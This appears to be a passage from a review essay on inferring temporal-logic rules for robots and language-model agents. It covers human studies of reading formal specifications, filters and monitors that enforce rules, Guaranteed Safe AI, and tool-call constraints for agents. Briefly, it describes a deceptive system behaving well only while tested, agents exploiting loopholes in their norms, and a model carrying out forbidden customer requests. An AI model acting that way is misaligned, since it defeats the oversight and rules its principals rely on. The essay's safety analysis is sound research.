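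People who have studied LTL are therefore fairly good at judging whether a trace satisfies a formula and much worse at writing formulas. An overseer mostly needs to read formulas, which is easier. But the case for inferred rules also depends on overseers being able to correct a wrong rule, which requires writing at least part of a formula.

The same misreadings kept appearing in the 2022 study:

- Some people think "until" allows the second event never to happen. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating formulas. They would probably think that a robot that never reaches the charger can satisfy ¬red U yellow.
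- Others think the first condition of an "until" has to stop holding when the second begins.
- Some apply a condition to the wrong step, for example to the next state instead of the current one.
- Many add an "always" that isn't in the formula.

A reader who mentally adds an "always" to a formula could miss an inference error. Fahim and colleagues' program returned ¬x₀ in place of G ¬x₀, where G means "always", and a reader who supplied the missing G would approve the incorrect formula.

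### A misread formula

Another common mistake concerns "eventually". Suppose an overseer wants a robot to enter the water exactly once, and sees the formula

F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue),

where X φ ("next φ") holds if φ holds at the next position. It is tempting to read this as "the robot eventually enters the water, and after that it never does so again". Here is a trace in which the robot goes in twice.

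| Position | Tile | Is the robot on blue now, and never again afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | no |
| 1 | blue | no, because it returns at position 3 |
| 2 | brown | no |
| 3 | blue | yes |
| 4 | brown | no |
| 5 | plain | no |
| 6 | yellow | no |

"Eventually" requires a "yes" at only one position, and position 3 has one, so the trace satisfies the formula. Someone who assumes that "eventually" refers to the first visit to the water would check position 1 and conclude that the trace violates it. But the formula allows any number of visits, as long as there is a last one. A correct version is ¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue), which requires the robot's first visit to be its last.

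In the 2022 study, two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made this mistake when writing formulas. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If specialists write this formula when they mean "exactly once", an overseer could easily read it that way.

### Foreseeing every behaviour

Siu and colleagues tested foresight directly. They asked 62 adults to check plans for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it avoids the red agents, which don't move, and brings a flag back to its home region. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification that blue's plans had to satisfy. Participants chose one of three answers:

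- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- The specification is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.
- The specification is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.

In the study by Siu and colleagues, each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols. Participants saw some as raw formulas, some as indented English text with every symbol translated, and some as decision trees. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from formal methods research groups, and they classed 13 participants as familiar with formal methods.

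On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually missed when a specification allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, as an overseer might stop after checking the detour in the lava grid. They also reanalysed the trace judgements from the 2022 LTL study and saw signs of a similar bias, with participants finding it harder to recognise that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

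Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (its correlation with accuracy was 0.28). Participants who had it were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Experts' confidence would therefore be of little use to an organisation deciding which rules to check again.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. A reader of the English text still has to work out which plans the conditions allow.

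Siu and colleagues also checked whether earlier work had tested its claims about readability. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic and described something as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science research in support, but none used that research in its method or tested its specifications on anyone but the authors. Siu told MIT News that the claim of interpretability might be true in a restricted and abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation".

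### Asking people to draw examples

If people approve bad specifications because they consider too few plans, making them work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this with 55 participants in a simpler game. The blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants had to judge each of ten specifications, 43 to 97 symbols long, as either valid or invalid.

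One group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". A second group had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any path that didn't satisfy the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
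| Drawing, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures exclude eight people who gave up. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so participants spent nearly twice as long for little or no gain. Guessing between the two answers in this experiment would give 50% accuracy, so the overall accuracy of 65% may not be an improvement on the 45% in the first experiment.

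Part of the problem was that people misunderstood the specifications. In the group whose paths were not checked, 34% of the paths violated the specification. But people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They could understand the specification well enough to find three winning paths and still not look for a losing one.

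One participant had a more promising method. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and, if it couldn't, checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such failures, and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants are better at it. They also suggest having a computer generate traces that only just satisfy the specification, since those are likely to include cases nobody had thought of.

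### Asking people to judge examples

A computer can also choose the examples and leave people only to judge them. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that works this way:

1. A person describes a rule in ordinary language.
2. A language model proposes several formal versions.
3. The tool finds examples that some versions accept and others reject.
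4. The person accepts or rejects each example, and the tool drops any version that collects two votes against it.

For LTL, Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people online who had programming experience but no assumed knowledge of temporal logic. The candidate formulas were right and wrong answers that trained participants had written in earlier studies, rather than output from a language model. One of the three tasks was "red is on in exactly one state", and its candidates included the misleading "eventually" formula. The novices judged sequences of coloured lights and never saw a formula. They ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained participants in two earlier studies. The difference was statistically clear only for the "exactly one state" task. Novices who got that task right typically judged 14 examples.

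This result is encouraging, but it isn't a comparison of judging examples with reading formulas, because the trained participants had to write their own formulas. The novices failed to select a correct formula 44% of the time, even though their candidates always included one.

Prasad and colleagues did make the direct comparison in two other formal languages: regular expressions, which describe patterns of text, and policies about who may access what. For each language, a control group of 50 chose from four candidates without the tool. Across seven problems, the control groups' accuracy ranged from 22% to 62%, while groups that judged examples scored between 58% and 84%. The improvement was significant for five of the seven problems in at least one version of the tool. Showing people the candidates alongside the examples made no significant difference.

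Siu and colleagues suggest that people might do better at choosing the valid specification from several than at judging one alone. That may be true, but the control groups were still unreliable at choosing from a list, at least in these two languages.

In one of the regular expression problems, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26% of the control group noticed, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. An overseer is in the same position when an inference method lacks a proposition that the correct formula needs. Judging examples would help the overseer notice, though about a third of the people who judged them in this test did not.

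People also misjudge examples. In pilot tests with regular expressions, PICK at first dropped a candidate after one vote against it, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two votes reduced the problem. Roy and Huang's learner is also meant for people who know what behaviour they want but can't write it in temporal logic. A single wrong answer can eliminate the right formula, so the learner would probably need a similar allowance for error.

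### Practice and translation

Practice may also help people read formulas. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that sets questions based on each user's earlier mistakes. Users can step through a trace and see which parts of a formula hold at each position. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The most common mistake, behind 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume an "always" that wasn't in the formula. These figures show what people find difficult, but they don't measure whether practice improves their understanding.

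Translating formulas into English can create new problems. The tutor's automatic translation of F(n → G z) is "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which is arguably harder to follow than the formula. A language model could write something more fluent, but an overseer would then be relying on the model to interpret the formula correctly. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) note that language models translating English requirements into temporal logic often produce incorrect formulas that need extensive checking, and they propose a system called ARTEMIS to reduce that work. In the first capture-the-flag experiment, the English text had no significant translation errors, but people still did no better with it.

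### Whether the tests were too hard

Most participants in the capture-the-flag experiments were new to formal specifications, had a single session and were judging an abstract game. A professional reviewer would know the system, have more time and face worse consequences for a mistake. But the specifications in the experiments were simpler than the rules that most mobile robots would need, and the researchers could state the conditions for winning in a sentence. Siu and colleagues accept that their figures don't predict how well people would validate real robots.

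A better reason for caution is that participants had to decide whether a specification guaranteed complete success. An overseer who only wants to check that a robot will avoid the lava can look for G ¬red in a list of rules that must all hold. The other rules can't weaken it, so the overseer doesn't have to imagine every possible trace. The experiments don't show that people fail at this, and the low error rates for judging traces suggest that trained readers would usually succeed.

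But an overseer who looks for G ¬red already knows that lava is the danger. An overseer reviewing an inferred specification also has to notice if a ban expires after two moves, or if the specification doesn't rule out some other kind of harm. The experiments suggest that people are poor at this, and that training in formal methods doesn't make them much better.

A program could do some of this checking if someone wrote the intended behaviour as a separate formula, such as "reach yellow and never touch red". The program could then search for a trace that satisfies the inferred rule but violates the intended one. It would quickly find the route through the lava in the opening example. The same search could have settled the cases in both capture-the-flag experiments. The researchers used game rules so that each case would have a definite answer, but they meant those rules to represent intentions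 that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

For intentions like that, a program can find unusual traces, but a person has to judge them. The results from PICK suggest that people are better at judging traces than at inspecting formal expressions. That makes a weaker version of premise 5 more plausible, namely that people can check a formula through well-chosen examples. In that case, the overseer might never need to read the formula, and its main advantage is that a program can work out exactly where it differs from another one.

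### What a comparison with rewards would need

None of these experiments included a group that read reward functions, so the 45% result doesn't show that people would understand reward functions any better. The earlier studies of learned rewards don't show this either, because they relied mostly on the researchers' own inspection or on a neural network in place of a human reader.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes a step towards testing how people work with reward functions. In its experiment, people gave corrective demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its learned reward, and after reading an explanation of the feature the robot was uncertain about. The design compares ways of helping people correct a reward, so it would need another group working with formulas to compare the two approaches.

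To compare rewards and formulas directly, researchers could infer one of each from the same demonstrations and give them to different groups of readers. A third group would see only recordings of the agent. To separate the effect of representation from that of length, the researchers would need rewards written as short programs as well as neural networks, and long formulas as well as short ones. Readers would also need comparable tools, such as a solver that finds the best policy for a reward and a program that finds unusual traces for a formula. Half of the rewards and formulas should contain a planted fault, so that a reader who approves everything doesn't get a good score.

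The choice of questions could decide the result. Suppose one group sees a reward of −2 for lava and 10 for the charger, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the other sees G ¬red ∧ F yellow. The formula group can tell immediately whether an agent that follows its instructions will enter the lava, while the reward group has to work out which route is worth more. But the reward group can work out that the agent will take the shortest safe route, which the formula group can't tell because any safe route to the charger satisfies the formula. A fair test would have to include both kinds of question, in proportions that match what overseers need to know.

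## Making an agent keep to a specification, and checking that it does

Premise 6 is that designers can make the agent keep to the formula. If they have an accurate model of the environment, an algorithm can compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. But many learned agents work in environments nobody has modelled accurately, so their designers have to rely on weaker methods.

### From a formula to a policy

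On the original grid, every route from the water to the charger that avoids the lava crosses the drying mat, so the drying rule makes no difference. On this map the robot can skip the mat:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | red (lava) | yellow (charger) |
| Middle row | blue (water) | centre (plain) | side (plain) |
| Bottom row | wall | brown (drying mat) | wall |

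The centre tile is slippery. Whichever way the robot tries to leave it, there is a 10% chance that it slides into the lava. The robot has to reach the charger, stay off red and dry off after touching water.

The first step is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the colour of each tile the robot enters. The entries in this table are the automaton's next states:

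| Current state | blue | brown | yellow | red | plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | wet | dry | done | failed | dry |
| wet | wet | dry | failed | failed | wet |

The run ends at "done" or "failed".

The second step joins the automaton to the map. Each state of the combined process, called the product, is a pair (s, q) of a tile and an automaton state. Kasenberg and Scheutz give the standard definition. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with action a is

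- P(s′ | s, a), if reading the colour of s′ takes the automaton from q to q′
- 0 otherwise.

Seven tiles and four automaton states make 28 pairs, of which the robot can reach 11. The product is useful because the robot's best move from the centre tile depends on its history. It should go down to the mat if it is wet and right if it is dry. In the product, being wet on the centre tile and being dry on it are different states, so an ordinary planning algorithm can assign a different move to each.

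The third step is to calculate v, the highest probability of reaching "done" from each pair. v is 1 at "done" and 0 at "failed". At any other pair, each move gives an average of v over the possible next pairs, and v is the highest of these averages.

| Pair | Best move | v |
|---|---|---|
| side, dry | up to the charger | 1 |
| centre, dry | right | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| mat, dry | up | 0.9 |
| centre, wet | down to the mat | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
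| water, wet | right | 0.81 |
| start, dry | down into the water | 0.81 |

The best policy on this map therefore succeeds 81% of the time. For larger products, a linear program can find the same values by computing the smallest v for which no move from any pair leads to a higher average v than the pair's own.

Some formulas concern behaviour that never ends, such as returning to the charger again and again. For these, Kasenberg and Scheutz use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which lists states that a run must visit infinitely often and others that it may visit only finitely often. The planner looks for groups of pairs, each made up of a world state and an automaton state, in which the robot can stay forever while meeting these conditions. Once inside, the robot can choose at random among the moves that keep it there, so the planner only has to maximise the probability of getting in.

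In a world without chance, a simpler Büchi automaton is enough, and Tumova and colleagues describe planning as a search for a path that ends in a loop. Using a Büchi automaton can require a guess about the future. For the rule "from some point on, stay dry forever", the guess is when that point has arrived. A planner that controls every outcome can make the guess come true, but in a world with chance the robot might slip into the water afterwards. The planner then generally needs a deterministic automaton, whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which is another practical reason to prefer short rules.

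### Penalties and multipliers

Without an exact model, a designer can use an inferred rule in four main ways: as a penalty, as a limit in constrained optimisation, as a filter on the agent's actions, or as a monitor.

A designer can penalise the agent by subtracting from its reward whenever it breaks the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a system of this kind called AJAR, in which a separate component evaluates the agent's behaviour and adds a numerical score to the task reward. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy obeys the rule, but training may not find that policy, and Alcaraz warns that trial-and-error training doesn't guarantee what an agent learns. For a rule about order, the agent also has to observe the automaton's state. Otherwise, it can't predict when the same charger will bring a penalty.

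Constrained optimisation adjusts the penalty automatically, raising its weight, or multiplier, while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise, as in Kim and colleagues' middle loop. Suppose the owner in the original grid example allows the robot to cross the lava on one trip in twenty. After each round of training, the algorithm changes the weight by 0.1 × (share of trips through lava − 0.05).

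When the weight is below 1.71, the best policy always crosses, so the weight rises by 0.095. When it is above 1.71, the best policy never crosses, so the weight falls by only 0.005. Each round of crossing is followed by about nineteen rounds of detours. Averaged over training, the robot crosses as often as the limit allows, but no single policy crosses at that rate. A designer who stops after the wrong round will deploy a robot that goes through the lava on every trip. To keep to the limit, the designer has to deploy a random mixture of the policies from many rounds. The robot also breaks the rule during training, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator.

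### Filters and monitors

A filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Using the product, a designer can find the pairs from which the robot can always avoid failure and block every move that might leave that set. If the model includes everything that could happen, the filter prevents even an untrained policy from breaking the rule.

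On the slippery map, this filter keeps the robot from ever reaching the charger. Every move out of the centre tile might end in the lava, so the filter never lets the robot enter that tile. The designer has to accept some risk and block only the moves whose risk is above a chosen limit. This kind of filter also can't make the robot finish its task, because a robot that stays at the start forever doesn't violate any prohibition.

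For continuous motion, Tumova and colleagues describe filters built from control barrier functions. Suppose a robot must stay half a metre from a wall, and let h be its distance from the wall minus 0.5. The filter limits how fast h may fall to α × h, where α is a constant the designer chooses. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away, but at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose. This example assumes that the robot can change speed immediately. Tumova and colleagues say that finding valid barrier functions for robots whose controls have limits, such as weak brakes, is a difficult open problem.

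A monitor runs the automaton on the colours the robot's sensors report and raises an alarm when the automaton reaches the "failed" state. It needs no model of the environment and no access to the policy. It produces the record that investigators would need after an accident, but it doesn't prevent violations. It can report a violation of "eventually reach the charger" only if the rule includes a deadline, because without one the robot might still get there.

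The four methods respond differently to an incorrect rule. Suppose the rules inferred for the original grid correctly forbid the lava but wrongly forbid the water, which the robot has to cross.

| Method | What the guarantee depends on | Effect of the false ban on water |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | a large enough penalty, and training that finds the best policy | the robot still charges if the penalty for water is below 7.29 |
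| Multiplier | training that converges, and the right mixture of policies | the weight rises until the robot stays at the start |
| Filter | a model that includes every possible outcome | the robot can't leave the start |
| Monitor | correct sensor readings | the robot charges, with a false alarm on every trip |

(The first three also depend on correct sensor readings.)

None of the methods helps if the ban on lava is missing. The robot is then free to cross the lava, and the monitor reports no violation. It might be sensible to monitor a newly inferred rule at first, and to enforce it with a filter only after people have investigated the alarms. This would expose false bans before they stop the robot from working, but it would not reveal missing ones.

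### Composing learned behaviours at run time

Planning on the product requires the probability of each outcome, which is hard to obtain for a robot arm handling objects. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) replace these probabilities with predictions learned from demonstrations. They train two neural networks on the same recordings, without using any formulas. One proposes short sequences of movements. The other predicts which propositions, such as "the light is on", will be true the next time any of them changes.

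When someone supplies a formula, the robot repeats four steps:

1. The first network proposes several sequences of movements.
2. The second network predicts the outcome of each.
3. The program works out which automaton states each outcome could lead to, and gives a higher score to states that are closer to satisfying the formula.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score and updates the automaton with what it observes.

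Suppose the robot is wet, and the program scores "dry" at 0.9 and "failed" at 0. A sequence with a 70% chance of reaching the mat next and a 30% chance of reaching the charger scores 0.63. A sequence with those chances reversed scores 0.27, so the robot chooses the first and heads for the mat.

In a simulation of a robot arm with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, the networks learned from six hours of human play. Without retraining, the robot satisfied six multi-part instructions in 94.3% of runs on average. After 130 demonstrations of picking up and pouring from a box of crackers, a real arm alternated between two bowls for three full cycles in all five trials. Zoellner and colleagues also added restrictions that the networks had not been trained on, such as keeping out of a region. Adjusting the chosen movements to increase the safety margin raised the share of runs that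 completed the task and obeyed the restriction from 14% to 92.7%.

This comes close to providing the benefit claimed for formulas, since an overseer could correct an inferred rule and the robot would immediately act on the new version. But Zoellner and colleagues don't guarantee that the robot will satisfy every formula, because the robot looks only one outcome ahead. They also assume a fixed set of propositions and a known way of telling when each is true.

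Their comparison with two earlier methods shows that checking only a plan can be misleading. For single goals such as closing the drawer, those methods produced plans that satisfied the formula in every trial, but the robot's success rate was low. The planned movements did not reliably close the drawer, even though it closed in the plan.

### What a proof of compliance leaves out

A proof that the robot reaches the charger safely with probability 0.81 holds only for a particular policy, formula and model. If the real centre tile is more slippery than the model assumes, and the robot slides into the lava 20% of the time, the same policy succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model doesn't match the real floor.

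The theorem also assumes that the robot's sensors identify each colour correctly. If the camera misidentifies mud on the centre tile as the brown mat, the wet robot will record that it has dried off and go straight to the charger.

| Tile | True colour | Camera's reading | True automaton state | Recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | plain | plain | dry | dry |
| water | blue | blue | wet | wet |
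| centre | plain | brown | wet | dry |
| side | plain | plain | wet | dry |
| charger | yellow | yellow | failed | done |

The robot charges while wet, and the record wrongly shows that it complied. A filter or monitor that uses the same camera makes the same mistake.

If the camera makes this error on one trip in five, the true success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.81, or about 65%. The recorded rate rises to about 83%, because on the trips with the error the robot crosses the slippery tile only once. An overseer who compared the record with the proof would find the robot doing slightly better than the proof guarantees. Discovering the problem would require a separate source of evidence, such as a moisture sensor at the charger.

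Tumova and colleagues describe planners that allow for noisy sensors by working with a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions. In one example, the robot detours through well-lit areas, where it can locate itself more accurately. This helps when the designer knows roughly how the sensors err, but it would not help with a hazard nobody had anticipated, such as mud.

A proof also doesn't cover behaviour that the rule doesn't mention. The robot could satisfy every formula in this section while blocking a corridor or running over a cable. Alcaraz describes a more troubling possibility, norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit loopholes in its norms. For example, if a delivery van may use the bus lane only when the road is blocked, it could block the road itself and then use the lane. This complies with the rule as written, so even a perfect filter or monitor would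 not block or flag it.

### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of checking to powerful AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

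The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give the same assurance, because testers may miss a failure and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

Inferred formulas would serve as the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, for no specification, to level 7, for a complete account of what people want. Level 4 is a logical formula in which neural networks are used to evaluate some of the propositions. Level 5 is a specification that AI has assembled from parts, all of which people have audited. They mention an early version of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method as one way to learn a specification, so an inferred formula might reach level 4 or 5.

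The audit is the difficult part of level 5, since people judged only 45% of specifications correctly in Siu and colleagues' experiment. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having AI generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. This is more promising because people did much better when they judged examples. The specification's accuracy also matters more for a capable system, because a measure of harm that works in ordinary situations may fail once a strong planner looks for ways to satisfy it.

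The most common objection is about the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers who used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 could guarantee that bugs would not make the program fail, but not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson expects the gap between model and world to be far larger for threats such as engineered viruses, where a precise model would have to include the human body.

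Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. On the slippery map, the designer could assume only that the chance of sliding is at most 20%, and prove that the robot succeeds at least 64% of the time on any floor within that limit. While the robot runs, a monitor can count the slides and switch to a simpler backup controller if there are too many.

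The guarantee is conditional, and this kind of monitoring checks the condition. One critic, in a comment on Ammann's post, therefore seems to go too far in saying that such monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the critic is right that "guaranteed safe" is easy to misunderstand. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how quickly the assurance weakens. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest, among other things, approving a system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues.

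The approach suits areas that science already describes well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do.

A second objection is about the specification, and better physics would not answer it. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter accepts that programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but says it is much harder to specify that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answers that people should design infrastructure so that they can prove it secure. This would protect only the infrastructure they rebuild that way.

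The objection that proofs take too much work has become weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a related programme called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without its help. A later update to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

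In those areas, engineers can often write the specification themselves and model the system almost exactly. People have more reason to infer rules from demonstrations when they can't easily state what they want, as with driving near a school or helping someone at home. In such cases the world model has to include people, and even a proof that is easy to produce would depend on that model.

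## Readable rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Some of the text goes to a person, and the rest is tool calls, which name a program and give its inputs, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Designers usually use ordinary language to tell the agent how to behave, through training and a written policy at the start of each conversation.

Formal or written rules for these agents can come from four sources:

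- A person writes them by hand.
- A model or another program translates them from a policy in ordinary language.
- A model proposes them after reading records of what an agent did.
- An algorithm works them out from people's choices between pairs of responses.

With the first two, someone already knows the rule and only has to express it. The last two infer a rule from behaviour, so only they test premises 3 and 4. Handwritten and translated rules can still test whether formulas suit these agents (premise 2) and whether designers can make the agents follow them (premise 6).

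### From a tool-call log to a trace

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each tool call as a name, inputs, a result and a position in the log. The trace is the sequence of these records. The propositions are facts about the calls, such as "the agent called the search tool". Because software logs each call exactly, these propositions are usually more reliable than those drawn from a robot's camera.

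The rule "never issue a refund before verifying the customer's identity" becomes

G(refund → O verified).

In words: whenever the agent issues a refund, it must already have verified the customer. Here is a short log to check against it.

| Position | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | find customer by email | no such customer |
| 1 | find customer by email | customer 17 |
| 2 | refund order 88, which belongs to customer 42 | refund issued |

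The log satisfies the rule from position 0 onwards whether "verified" means that the agent called the lookup tool or that the lookup found someone. But if "verified" means that the lookup found the owner of the order, the refund at position 2 violates the rule. The formula is the same in all three cases, so a reader also has to check the definition of "verified".

The last definition compares two pieces of data, the customer found and the owner of the order. Plain LTL has no variables, so it would need a separate proposition for every order. The rule languages for tool calls therefore add variables, which allow rules such as "for every order x, whenever the agent refunds x, it has already verified the owner of x".

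### Enforcing the order of tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a filter that enforces handwritten rules of this kind. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule. If none could, the model has to generate a different call. A rule such as "close every file you open" therefore blocks no calls as long as the agent can still close the file.

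Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agents' instructions included the company's written policy whether or not the filter was used.

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy, no filter | Followed it and completed the task, no filter | Followed it and completed the task, with filter |
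|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With the filter, every model followed the policy in every run. The filter's design guarantees this because it blocks any call that breaks a rule. The guarantee covers only the rules as Kamath and colleagues encoded them.

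The agents also completed more tasks, which is the more informative result. The two stronger models improved slightly, while Qwen3-32B roughly doubled its score. With the filter, Qwen3-32B's average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without the filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 13 of them and carried out the harmful request in five. With the filter, it did neither. Both closed models in these tests are more than a year old, so current ones may follow a written policy more reliably. But the filter guarantees that a model follows the rules it contains, which a written policy cannot do.

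Other filters have done worse on the same kind of task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of formal methods for language-model agents. In one of these, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues tested a system on τ-bench with two open models. It blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues say Agent-C did better because it has the model produce a permitted alternative, while a simpler filter only blocks the action. They rate the evidence on this as very uncertain because it comes from single studies.

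Some of Agent-C's rules depend on what the customer says. The policy requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before certain actions, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool for the agent to record the customer's approval. The solver can check that the record comes before the action, but not that the customer agreed, because that depends on the meaning of the conversation.

### Following a longer procedure

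A refund rule concerns two calls, but some procedures have dozens of steps. Elkoussy and Perez wrote twelve procedures with branches and loops, requiring 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't rely on knowledge of the subject. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and turns its log into a set of rules. The program's author already knew the procedure, so this isn't inference in the earlier sense.

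Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

The score shows where an agent goes wrong, but because it averages over rules, following the others can offset breaking one, which a prohibition does not allow. An agent that breaks only the rule about verifying identity, out of twenty equally weighted rules, scores 0.95.

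Elkoussy and Perez ran seven open models 360 times each. The models usually chose the right tools but often called them in the wrong order. Depending on the model, they passed 11% to 69% of the checks on overall order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of these checks. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on order, at 69%, but gave the right answer only 43% of the time. An overseer who looked only at final answers would have preferred DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Qwen3-Next-80B.

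Elkoussy and Perez then enforced the rules during the run in two ways. A mild version blocked an offending call once and warned the model. It raised the compliance scores of five of the seven models, for example from 0.79 to 0.96 for Gemma-4-31B, and slightly lowered the scores of the other two, which had done well without enforcement. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower under it than with no enforcement. They warn that stopping halfway through a real transaction could itself do harm.

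The same rules can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward weighted half on compliance score, a quarter on correct answers and a quarter on similarity to the correct log. On the full benchmark, the model's average compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. On two kinds of procedure absent from its training, that share rose from 8% to 46%. A person can read this reward rule by rule, although the agent can still make up for breaking one rule by following another.

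Outside a benchmark, experts would have to write the rules. Elkoussy and Perez did not study how well experts would write them or how a wrong rule would affect the scores and the training.

### Translating a written policy

Many organisations already have a written policy, so the easiest way to get formal rules may be to have a language model translate it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a system that extracts checkable rules from an agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Some of these rules forbid particular sequences of calls, and others set limits, such as one tool call at a time.

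Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. When Qwen3-8B worked under the translated rules, it followed the policy in every run and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same as under the handwritten rules. The two sets of rules differed because Claude had added some redundant checks. The result is promising, but it covers only one policy, with clear rules and tools that match them.

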